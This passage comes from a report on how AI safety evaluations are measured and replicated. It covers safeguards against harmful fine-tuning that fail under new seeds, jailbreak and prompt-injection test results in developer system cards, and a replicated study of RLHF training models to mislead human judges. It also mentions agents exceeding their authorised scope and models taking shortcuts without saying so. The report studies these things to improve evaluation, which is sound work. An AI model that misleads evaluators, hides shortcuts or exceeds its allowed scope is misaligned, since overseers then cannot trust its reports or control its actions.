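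There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split doesn't show how often a false difference would appear. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that frequency in 2021 on Atari 100k, a benchmark of video games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that comparing average scores from five runs per game would make a useless change look beneficial at least half the time. If researchers simply pick the higher of two averages, a useless change will win about half of its comparisons anyway. The more damaging finding was that several widely cited improvements on Atari 100k vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues took the uncertainty into account. They proposed an averaging rule that drops the top and bottom quarter of runs, so that one lucky seed can't determine the result.

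Repeating an experiment exactly can also reproduce a misleading score. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that rebuilt six programs from a 2018 contest in judging arguments. One program's score matched the original exactly, the other five came within 0.036, and the ranking was identical. But both sets of scores came from data that contained accidental clues to the right answers. When the team ran the same programs on a corrected version of the data, the scores were much lower.

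People can also disagree about whether a replication has succeeded. Four teams repeated a study of automatic essay grading, and all got scores that differed from the original ones by similarly large amounts. Only one team concluded that the replication had failed.

### A fairness gain from a moving threshold

A more recent case is closer to AI safety because its metric counts violations of a rule. FACTER (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) is a method for making a language model's film recommendations fairer, so that people with similar tastes get similar suggestions whatever their age, gender or occupation.

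FACTER gives each recommendation a score that rises with two things: its distance from a film the user really chose, and its distance from what similar users in other groups were offered. A score above a threshold counts as a violation. After each violation, the method updates the threshold:

new threshold = 0.95 × old threshold + 0.05 × violating score.

It also adds warnings to the model's instructions when violations form a pattern. A violating score is always above the threshold, so the threshold can only rise. If the threshold is 1.0 and a recommendation scores 2.0, the new threshold is 1.05, and a later recommendation that scores 1.04 will pass. The number of violations can therefore fall even if the recommendations stay just as unfair.

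Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, counted violations with the moving threshold and with a fixed one. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Data set | Ordinary instructions, fixed threshold | FACTER, moving threshold | FACTER, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 42.7 | 9.0 | 35.3 |
| Amazon | 107.7 | 3.0 | 110.7 |

On MovieLens, FACTER appears to cut violations by 79% with the moving threshold, but by only 17% with the fixed one. The 17% drop is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. On Amazon, violations appear to fall by 97% with the moving threshold but rise by 3% with the fixed one. The original paper reported reductions from 112 to 5 and from 198 to 18, but did not make clear at what point it measured the violations.

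The replicators then gave the model a fixed list of 40 films to rank, so they no longer had to match free text to a catalogue, and found the same pattern. On MovieLens, FACTER had 7.7 violations with the moving threshold and 60.3 with the fixed one, compared with 61.3 for ordinary instructions. Adding a single instruction to be fair, without FACTER, resulted in 55.7 violations.

The FACTER paper and its released code also define the metrics differently. One fairness measure in the paper compares the model's internal weights for two groups of users, although FACTER is meant for models whose weights are hidden. The code compares the average recommendations for the two groups. A developer could report either quantity under the same name.

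The published scores also don't match the test the paper describes, which has one correct film per user. In that test, recall is 1 if the film is among the ten recommendations and 0 otherwise. NDCG gives less credit the further down the list the film appears, so it can't exceed recall. Yet the paper reports an NDCG of 0.445 and a recall of 0.389 for FACTER on MovieLens, so several films per user must have counted as correct. The replicators had to guess which ones, and used the films in each user's next ten reviews.

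With that guess, FACTER's NDCG was 0.029. The score of the model with ordinary instructions also fell, from 0.458 to 0.035, so FACTER's lower score doesn't mean that 93% of its benefit disappeared. Most of the drop probably comes from how the two teams chose and matched the correct films. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues call their study a best-effort audit for this reason. The two violation counts are more reliable, because they come from the same runs and differ only in the threshold.

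### A small gain that held

Replications can also support gains that look too small to trust. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) rebuilt a program that finds flaws such as blur, folds and ink in digital images of tissue slides. The program's main innovation was an extra training objective that pushes clean and flawed images apart. In the rebuilt version, this objective raised the pooled F1 score from 0.673 to 0.688.

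Retraining the program with a second seed reproduced the gain, which was 0.0156 with the first seed (p = 0.031) and 0.0190 with the second (p = 0.005). The two estimates differ by 0.0034, about a fifth of the gain. Two seeds give a poor estimate of the spread across seeds, but they are much better evidence of a gain than a single run.

Other claims about the same program did not replicate. Moutselos and Maglogiannis couldn't establish that any version of the new method was better than another. When they compared the method with an established program, they found the reverse of the original study's ranking, but neither ranking was statistically supported.

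The test set explains why. It contains millions of pixels but only 24 slides, and four of these hold 70% of the labelled flaws. A pooled F1 score therefore depends mostly on four slides. The researchers express this as an effective sample size,

1 / Σwᵢ²,

where wᵢ is slide i's share of the labelled area. With equal shares, 24 slides would count as 24. If four slides shared 70% equally and the other twenty shared the rest, the result would be 7.9. The true shares are less even, and the effective size is 6.2. The uncertainty interval around a single F1 score is almost 0.4 wide.

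A gain of 0.0156 can be significant despite such a wide interval because the researchers tested both versions of the program on the same slides and used a paired comparison.

The published description also didn't explain how to decide which parts of an image contain tissue, a step that any such program needs and that could have changed the results. The rule that Moutselos and Maglogiannis used removed 41.4% of the labelled blur from the test but only 2.6% of the air bubbles, because blurred tissue looks more like an empty background. This changed the measured detection rate for one type of flaw by 36 percentage points, more than twenty times the gain in F1 that they had confirmed. A safety benchmark could have the same problem if it filtered out unreadable or incomplete answers before scoring and harmful answers were more likely to be among them.

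### Alignment results on a second test

At least one published safety gain did not hold up under different random seeds. When a developer releases a model's weights, users can train the model further, which may remove its safety training. Researchers have proposed safeguards meant to survive this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of them, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

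"On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" retested RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harmful uses. For RepNoise, it used the original code, data, settings and released model, and got the published result when the training examples stayed in their original fixed order. It then shuffled the examples and repeated the test with five seeds. The published result fell within the range of the five new results, but in some settings the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard. TAR also failed when the paper repeated its original tests with new seeds. Small changes to the training software, the settings or the wording of the test prompts could also weaken the measured protection.

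The rerun replaced one result with the worst of five, so it changed the rule for choosing which result to report as well as the seed. The stricter rule is fair here because the developers had claimed that their safeguards would withstand attackers, who can try more than once. But the worst run doesn't show how much protection remains on average. Qi and colleagues accept that the safeguards may still make attacks harder, and that later versions might do better.

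The reruns of jailbreak attacks and jailbreak detectors described earlier support the same conclusion. They also retested published safety evaluations, so the evidence on seeds and counting rules doesn't rely on analogies to mathematics or pathology.

Another well-known alignment result failed a retest for a different reason. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training models to produce answers people approve of. It reported that this training made models better at convincing people but not correct more often. In one experiment, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. A second model, the reward model, scored the argument.

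Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna had planned to build on this work but found problems with it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. The original code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the story, so training against it could teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

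With the original setup, the replication got roughly the original result: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The replication then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

When the new model was given the shortened stories, its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the full stories were responsible for most of the improvement. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The ICLR Blogposts analysis attributes that pattern entirely to the missing information, a claim this experiment doesn't support. Changing the model or adding reasoning may have been enough to remove the pattern.

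Fluri and Chandna retested only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the experiments with human judges. Wen told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often lack the full context too. Fluri and Chandna still consider the general risk plausible. The case suggests that faulty evaluations can also make models look less safe, since the suspected fault may have made a model look more misleading than it otherwise would have.

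The RepNoise, TAR and story experiments did not involve averaging by batch or changing the share of harmful cases. The claim that these two choices have inflated published alignment gains is therefore an inference from calculation, from detectors that performed worse with realistic prompts, and from cases in other fields, such as the four slides that dominate the pathology test. The same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks, so there is strong reason to think such inflation can happen, but this evidence does not establish how often it has.

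### Which papers get a second test

Failed replications can't supply that estimate either, because researchers don't choose papers to replicate at random. They may pick a result that looks suspicious, or one so influential that a failure would matter. They may also prefer clear claims, which are easier to test, though safeguards with vaguer claims may be no better. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR partly because the developers had stated exactly what each safeguard should withstand.

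Belz and colleagues gathered 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from research on language processing, where the second team had tried to keep everything the same. Only 77 pairs (15%) matched exactly. Of the other 436, the repeated score was worse in 59% and better in 41%. About three fifths of these differences were larger than 1% of the original score, and about a quarter were larger than 5%.

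If errors were equally likely in both directions, finding 59% in one direction would be very unlikely among 436 independent pairs. But the pairs come from only 34 pairs of papers, and errors in scores from the same paper tend to be correlated. Belz and colleagues also found most of their papers by searching for titles about reproduction, so their sample depends on which results the people who wrote those papers chose to reproduce and report.

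One study in the collection chose its papers at random, taking five from a 2011 conference and five from the 2016 edition, all with available code or data. Of 120 attempts to repeat a score, 60 matched the published score, 22 came out worse, 12 came out better and 26 failed. The repeated score was worse in 65% of the cases where the two differed, a share similar to that in the whole collection. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because researchers choose to repeat results they already doubt, although the sample is small enough that chance could explain the 65%.

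Published gains are likely to shrink somewhat when replicated, even if the papers are honest and the code is correct, because researchers are more inclined to publish a method after a lucky run than after an unlucky one.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used another way to avoid choosing papers because they looked suspect. They drew 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and sorted them by what each paper's researchers had released. They then chose 100 that needed only moderate computing power and had AI agents try to reproduce one central result from each.

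| Material released with the paper | Papers | Results the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

These percentages don't mean that most of the papers were wrong, because a more capable agent or a patient person might have succeeded where these agents failed. On average, the failed attempts used only 29% of the available computing budget, and the agents often wrote a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 effort by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. The gap between 64% and 15% is probably due more to differences in the replicators and the papers they attempted than to a decline in the quality of research.

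A comparable estimate for alignment would need a random sample of safety papers, a protocol set before anyone saw the new results, and replicators who could tell a false claim from their own mistakes. It would also need to record the size of each remaining gain. RepNoise, Open-RS and FACTER would all count as failures on a pass-or-fail list, but RepNoise lost its protection only in the worst runs, Open-RS kept less than a point of a reported gain of 10–15%, and most of FACTER's improvement came from a threshold that changed.

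## Surveys of what papers and developers report

Surveys of published reports can cover far more work than replications because surveyors don't have to rerun the experiments. Surveyors can count how many papers give an error bar or state the test settings, but they can't tell from these counts which results are wrong. An improvement reported without an error bar may still be large and real, and an error bar doesn't rule out a lucky run.

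### Benchmark papers and leaderboards

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. A language model first screened the papers, then people reviewed the remaining ones and found that they rarely used statistical tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a figure of 16%, which appears to come from this review and would mean that about 70 papers used such tests.

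Leaving out a statistical test matters most when results are close. If two models each get about half of 200 items right, chance alone can easily put one of them 5 points ahead. A gap of 30 points is convincing without a test. The 16% figure therefore doesn't measure how often researchers mistook chance for a real difference, although it does show that few of them check.

The review may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *EVALUATION CARDS*. To test a proposed reporting format, they compiled 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Much of the data came from a shared repository that outside groups contribute to.

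They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. The check covers how the model was prompted and how it generated answers, mainly the temperature, top-p (a second sampling setting), maximum answer length, prompt template and reasoning setting. Maximum answer length was one of the settings that varied most between teams in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest of reasoning models. The number of attempts and the seed are not among the main inputs, so a result could pass this check even if readers can't tell whether it is a one-shot rate or a best-of-100 rate.

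Developers' own reports were the least complete. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside party filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developer filled in 0.0%. Documentation of the benchmarks had a median of 10.7% of the fields filled in.

These percentages probably overstate how much developers leave out. Software gathers much of the information, so a setting can be missing from the database even though the developer published it. The 96.5% figure also counts a result missing one setting the same as a result missing all of them. And the collection isn't a random sample, because it depends on what people chose to contribute.

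Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can cross-check few scores. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't confirm that if the settings aren't reported.

### Why overlapping folds produce false positives

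Even a paper that includes a statistical test may use the wrong one. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare predictive models. It included only journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of at least 15. Of the 1,875 studies that compared models, 1,008 (54%) did not clearly apply a test or give an interval.

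Most of the other 867 studies either described their statistics too vaguely or did not base them on the scores of separate folds. The researchers also set aside 54 studies that gave only confidence intervals, because few explained clearly how they had calculated the intervals. Of the remaining 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that treats the folds as independent.

The folds in ten-fold cross-validation are not independent, because any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is also part of the training data for the other nine classifiers. If one method happens to suit a quirk of the data, it will tend to win on many folds at once. Winning on ten folds is therefore much weaker evidence than winning on ten separate data sets.

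The paired t-test, one of the two most common tests in these studies, takes the difference between two methods on each fold and estimates the standard error of the average difference from how much the folds vary. Let σ² be the true variance of these differences and ρ the correlation between any two of them. With ten folds,

true variance of the average = σ²(1 + 9ρ)/10,

but the test's estimate is, on average, σ²(1 − ρ)/10.

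The correlation makes the average less certain while making the folds look more alike, so the test underestimates the uncertainty. If ρ is only 0.1, the true standard error is about 1.45 times the estimated one, and a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time would do so about 15% of the time. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the false positive rate averaged 19%.

Repeating the cross-validation makes this worse. A hundred rounds with new splits produce 1,000 differences from the same data. The test treats them as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, so its error bar shrinks about tenfold even though the real uncertainty hardly changes. Zeng and colleagues found that the false-positive rate approached 100% as the number of rounds grew, although researchers often recommend repetition for more stable results.

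The problem was just as common in journals with stricter policies and in studies with open data or code, and it did not decline over the five years. The team had made the same mistake in some of its own earlier papers.

The 97% figure covers only the 204 studies that used fold-level tests and described them clearly, or 11% of the 1,875 studies that compared models. It doesn't mean that 97% of the findings are false. With a correlation of 0.1, a difference of five estimated standard errors is still more than three true standard errors. The findings most in doubt are those that only just reached significance.

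The figure applies to safety research that uses cross-validation to compare detectors, but not to most safety benchmarks, which test one finished model and have no folds. Testers can make a similar mistake in any safety test by treating ten variants of one jailbreak template as ten independent requests.

### Seven results from three developers

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards or model cards, documents that accompany a new model. The table below compares results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The figures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are taken from a summary of their card by the website Digital Applied (2026). All three companies have since released newer models.

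A dash means the detail doesn't appear beside the headline result. It may appear elsewhere, since these documents can be long (the Fable 5 card has 319 pages).

| Test | Items and attempts | Rule for combining results | Judge | Interval | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: known jailbreaks | Fixed set of prompts on three kinds of risk | Share of attacks refused | — | 95% | Absolute rates |
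| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: multi-turn jailbreaks | n attempts, for various n | Model must stay safe in all n | Scores answers by how much they could help with harm | — | Absolute rate for each n |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: indirect prompt injection | — | Average per query | — | — | Absolute rates, 96.23% to 99.79% safe |
| Digital Applied on Claude Fable 5: prompt injection in coding | 200 attempts per scenario | — | — | — | Absolute rates, 0.41% against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
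| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1: single harmful requests | — | — | — | — | In words: undesirable answers "somewhat more often" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash: text safety | — | — | Automated | — | Absolute change only, +1.17 points (worse) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash: safety in several languages | — | — | Automated | — | Absolute change only, −0.48 points (better) |

OpenAI combines attempts in two ways in the same card. The multi-turn test counts a set of n attempts as a failure if any answer is unsafe, while the prompt-injection result is an average over queries. The average failure rate for prompt injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is a drop of 3.6 percentage points or a relative reduction of 94%. If every query were independent and equally risky, the same improvement would lower the chance of at least one failure in 100 queries from 98% to 19%, a drop of 79 points.

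The Anthropic figures are ambiguous in the same way as the 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario could succeed in as many as 56% of the scenarios.

Google DeepMind gives only the change from the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and describes the two models as performing similarly. A rise of 1.17 points would more than double a violation rate of 1% but increase a rate of 20% by only about 6%. Readers also need the number of prompts to judge whether the change could be due to chance. At a violation rate of about 5%, a change of 1.17 points would be well short of statistical significance with 1,000 prompts per model and clearly significant with 10,000. Google DeepMind does specify that these are "automated evaluations and not human evaluation or red teaming".

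Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format. It lists a +0.10% change in the text-safety score, with the note "non-egregious", and its summary is that the model outperformed Gemini 3.0 Pro on safety and tone. If a lower score is better on this test too, the summary describes an overall improvement even though text safety got slightly worse.

Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 reports a decline without giving numbers. The company's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes the model's results on harmful requests as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Describing results in words avoids exaggerating a gain through false precision, but readers can't tell how large a "comparable" difference might be.

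### Ratios, counts and missing error bars

OpenAI's card also compares two models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's overview gives this ratio without the number of flags. A fall from 10 flags to 5 could easily be chance (p = 0.30), but a fall from 100 to 50 would be hard to explain by chance (p < 0.001). The number of tasks isn't enough to tell whether the difference is chance, because the precision of the ratio depends mainly on the number of flags.

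Elsewhere, OpenAI gives both rates. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. From these rates, readers can calculate a gain of 32.5 points, which could also be described as a 55% rise in refusals or a 79% fall in failures.

A result can also be convincing without an error bar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement reports a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. Astra did so in 0%. Even if each model had faced only 25 independent cases, 12 failures against none would give p < 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

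The 0% is a much less certain estimate of Astra's own failure rate, because with 25 cases the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

Raw counts let readers calculate a confidence interval themselves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November card, which reports that 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. The Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%. It accounts for chance in who took part, but not for the possibility that participants misjudged what they could have done without the model.

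Reporting the relative change in one measure can hide a change in another. Suppose new training cuts the number of shortcuts that a model openly discusses from 50 per 1,000 tasks to 20, but raises the number it takes without mentioning them from 10 to 40. The model still takes 60 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks. A developer who published only the 60% fall in openly discussed shortcuts would make a loss of transparency look like a safety gain.

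OpenAI sometimes examines declines more closely than improvements. For its image tests, it reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant, but it doesn't say there whether the improvements were significant. In the GPT-5.2 system card, one version of the model scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the automated grader. That explanation may well be right, but grader errors can also produce gains, and a developer who investigates only declines won't find those errors.

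### Test sets built from past failures

Developers also choose which prompts stay in a test. For the GPT-5.2 jailbreak test, OpenAI removed the prompts on which all its models had been consistently safe, because the set was "otherwise highly saturated".

Suppose an older model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a newer one fails on 10, and every model is always safe on 900 of the prompts. The failure rates are 2% and 1%. Without those 900 prompts, they are 20% and 10%. The gap grows from 1 point to 10, but in both cases the relative reduction is 50% and the gap is about two standard errors. Removing easy prompts saves effort and makes differences easier to see, but a gap in points on the smaller set can't be compared with one on the full set.

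Choosing prompts because an older model failed on them causes a larger bias. Suppose two models each always fail to refuse 200 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of these failures are on the same prompts. If the testers keep only the 200 prompts that the older model failed on, its refusal rate is 0%. The newer model refuses 160 of them, or 80%. The testers would measure an 80-point improvement even though the two models are equally safe on the full set.

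OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks uses prompts from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". That warning is about the level of the scores, but choosing prompts this way can also enlarge the gap between models.

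Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show that Astra didn't just learn to resist the attackers it trained against. But the comparison is still biased against the older models if that attacker also targeted them. Chu, Sun and Weng's defence, for instance, gained less once attackers targeted the defended model.

OpenAI's 95% intervals for this test describe only chance variation, so they don't account for the effect of how the prompts were chosen. The multi-turn test offers better evidence because its attackers respond to each model's answers and can change their strategy. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

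Comparisons between system cards are even less reliable. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in earlier cards. The figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models. Scores can also change with the amount of computation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card therefore shows results as a curve over several levels of reasoning effort, which OpenAI says "gives a fuller picture of what the model can do" than a single score. A developer who compared a new model at high effort with an old one at low effort could report a gain that came partly from the extra computation.

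## Reporting standards and what alignment evaluations still need

Readers can catch most of these problems only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. Governments and research bodies have begun to set out what these descriptions should include. Most of their guidance is voluntary, and most of it concerns tests of what models can do. Descriptions of tests of whether models behave safely need further information.

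### What the standards ask for

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. Its AI centre's news list shows none, but the list may be incomplete.

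NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (2026). A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, offers one way to calculate them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers who study AI agents, gives further details. Under the draft, evaluators choose the number of trials per item by weighing cost against uncertainty. The draft also suggests that they consider publishing item-level results alongside the totals, which would let readers try a different aggregation rule.

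The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has gone into more detail on aggregation. It published a preliminary list of practices in February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026) and its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance is voluntary and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

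The Network advises evaluators to run several trials per item and record how many. It also advises them to choose an aggregation rule that fits what they want to measure, and to document both the rule and the metric. Its examples of aggregation rules are the mean across trials, a majority vote, and pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is the counterpart of a best-of-K attack success rate. The Network also says evaluators should score every model with the same criteria and the same judge, and check the judge against people's verdicts on a representative sample. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals in one sentence, within a list of common problems to look for while debugging.

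The Network also advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to do so on different items from the ones they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Using separate items prevents evaluators from picking the settings that happen to do best on the final items, but it leaves fewer items to score. Of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, only 80 to 120 would remain. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error would rise from 1.1 percentage points with all 400 requests to 2.4 with 80.

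The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more closely tied to law. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must be sound within the test and carry over to real use, and other people must be able to get the same result.

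These three properties cover many of the faults described in earlier sections. A judge that makes more errors on one model than on another damages internal validity, and a balanced test set can damage external validity. Reproducibility is weaker protection than it sounds, because anyone who used the same batches and the same convention for 0/0 would get the same misleading per-batch F1.

The NeurIPS conference requires researchers to submit a completed checklist with each paper. The 2025 version includes a question about whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under its guidelines, researchers should explain how they calculated the error bars, which sources of variation the bars capture, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Researchers may answer "no" if they justify it, for instance by citing the amount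 of computation required. The checklist applies only to papers submitted to the conference, so a company that publishes a system card doesn't have to complete it.

### Where the guidance stops

The Network's guidance excludes red-team testing (in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave), including automated refusal tests. It also excludes tests of agents, although the Network says that many of its practices apply to them. The guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results.

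The guidance does not cover tests of jailbreak success, refusals on AdvBench, agents exceeding their authority or models deceiving people, although much of the evidence that a model is aligned comes from these tests. NIST's draft is less restrictive, since it focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness.

NIST has started on one of the missing areas, uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about them until 22 February 2027. These studies help evaluators judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they don't measure whether the model refuses or what it does when nobody is attacking it.

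Much of the existing advice would apply to safety tests without change, but some problems are specific to safety. The Network warns that poor elicitation, meaning a weak effort to draw out what a model can do, may underestimate its capabilities. A weak effort makes the developer's product look worse in a capability test, which gives the developer a reason to try harder, but it makes the product look safer in a jailbreak test.

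Guidance on intervals also needs to be more specific about rare failures. The Network lists standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals as options but doesn't say which suits a failure rate near zero, where the usual standard error is unreliable. Exam questions have no base rate or alarm threshold, so people writing guidance for such tests have little reason to mention either.

A third NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), provides templates for describing data sets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes separate filters that check a model's output, though they say much of the guidance would apply to those filters with some adaptation. Many published safety results depend on such filters, so a developer could complete the model template correctly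 and still omit the part of the product responsible for the gain.

### The Princeton researchers' comments

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of evaluations instead of an optional setting. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily from the early 2024 models to the late 2025 models, but reliability, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only marginally.

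The researchers distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three. The second has a 70% chance of completing each task. If each task is run five times, the first agent would complete 70% of the tasks in all five runs, while the second would do so for only about 17% (0.7⁵). Developers can restrict or repair the first agent on the three tasks it fails, but they can't identify such tasks for the second. The researchers therefore ask for the variance between runs on each task as well as the average.

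They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. An ordinary score counts an answer in the wrong format and the deletion of a company's database as one failure each. To measure severity, the researchers had a language model read the full record of each run, quote any breach of a set of rules and grade it. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, the most common breach for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores didn't show. This finding is their main argument for publishing transcripts.

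Some of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong, so agents that had confidently done the right thing looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent. They conclude that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. Repeating each task five times is a good way to measure inconsistency, but five runs are too few to find rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in 5% of its runs on a task, five runs will show no harm 77% of the time, so a claim about rare harm needs many more trials.

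### A minimum report for a safety gain

The faults described in earlier sections suggest seven things that a developer should publish with any claim that a model or safeguard has become safer. This list is a proposal, and each line would have exposed a particular fault:

| Line | What to state | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The formula, the level of averaging and the treatment of 0/0 | A detector that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0.80 by batch and 0 on the whole test set |
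| Base rate and threshold | The share of harmful cases, the threshold, the harmless cases used to set it, and the false-positive rate on realistic traffic | A precision of 94% on a balanced test falls to 1.6% when one case in 1,000 is harmful |
| Attempts | Tries per item for each system, and the rule for combining them | One attack gets 392 tries per request and its rival gets one |
| Seeds | The number of runs, what each seed changed, and how the developer picked the published run | The best of five runs adds 3.5 points to a method that does nothing, if the standard deviation is 3 points |
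| Interval | Raw counts, and a paired interval for the difference that allows for related items | An "83% reduction" rests on six failures against one |
| Judge | True- and false-positive rates for each system, with the number of human labels | Two equally safe systems score 14 points apart |
| Items | The result of every attempt on every item, and how the testers chose the items | A new model gains 80 points on prompts selected because the old model failed on them |

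Some lines need adapting to the test. A refusal test has no alarm threshold to report unless the system includes a filter, but the report does need to include the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Without that figure, a model that refused everything would have a perfect score.

Readers can use the item-level results to recalculate several of the other figures, but not to find runs the developer left out. The Network's glossary describes a partial remedy called preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before they start work on the model they will test.

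### One claim, filled in

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cuts harmful answers by 80%, from 5% to 1%, on a test of 400 harmful requests. The metric is not a problem here, because both figures are simple percentages of the 400 requests.

The line for attempts shows that the 5% and 1% failure rates were counted differently. The 5% comes from an earlier report that counted a request as a failure if any of the older model's five answers was harmful. The 1% comes from one answer per request. In the first of its five runs, the older model gave 10 harmful answers, or 2.5%, so the reduction is 60% when both models are scored on one answer per request.

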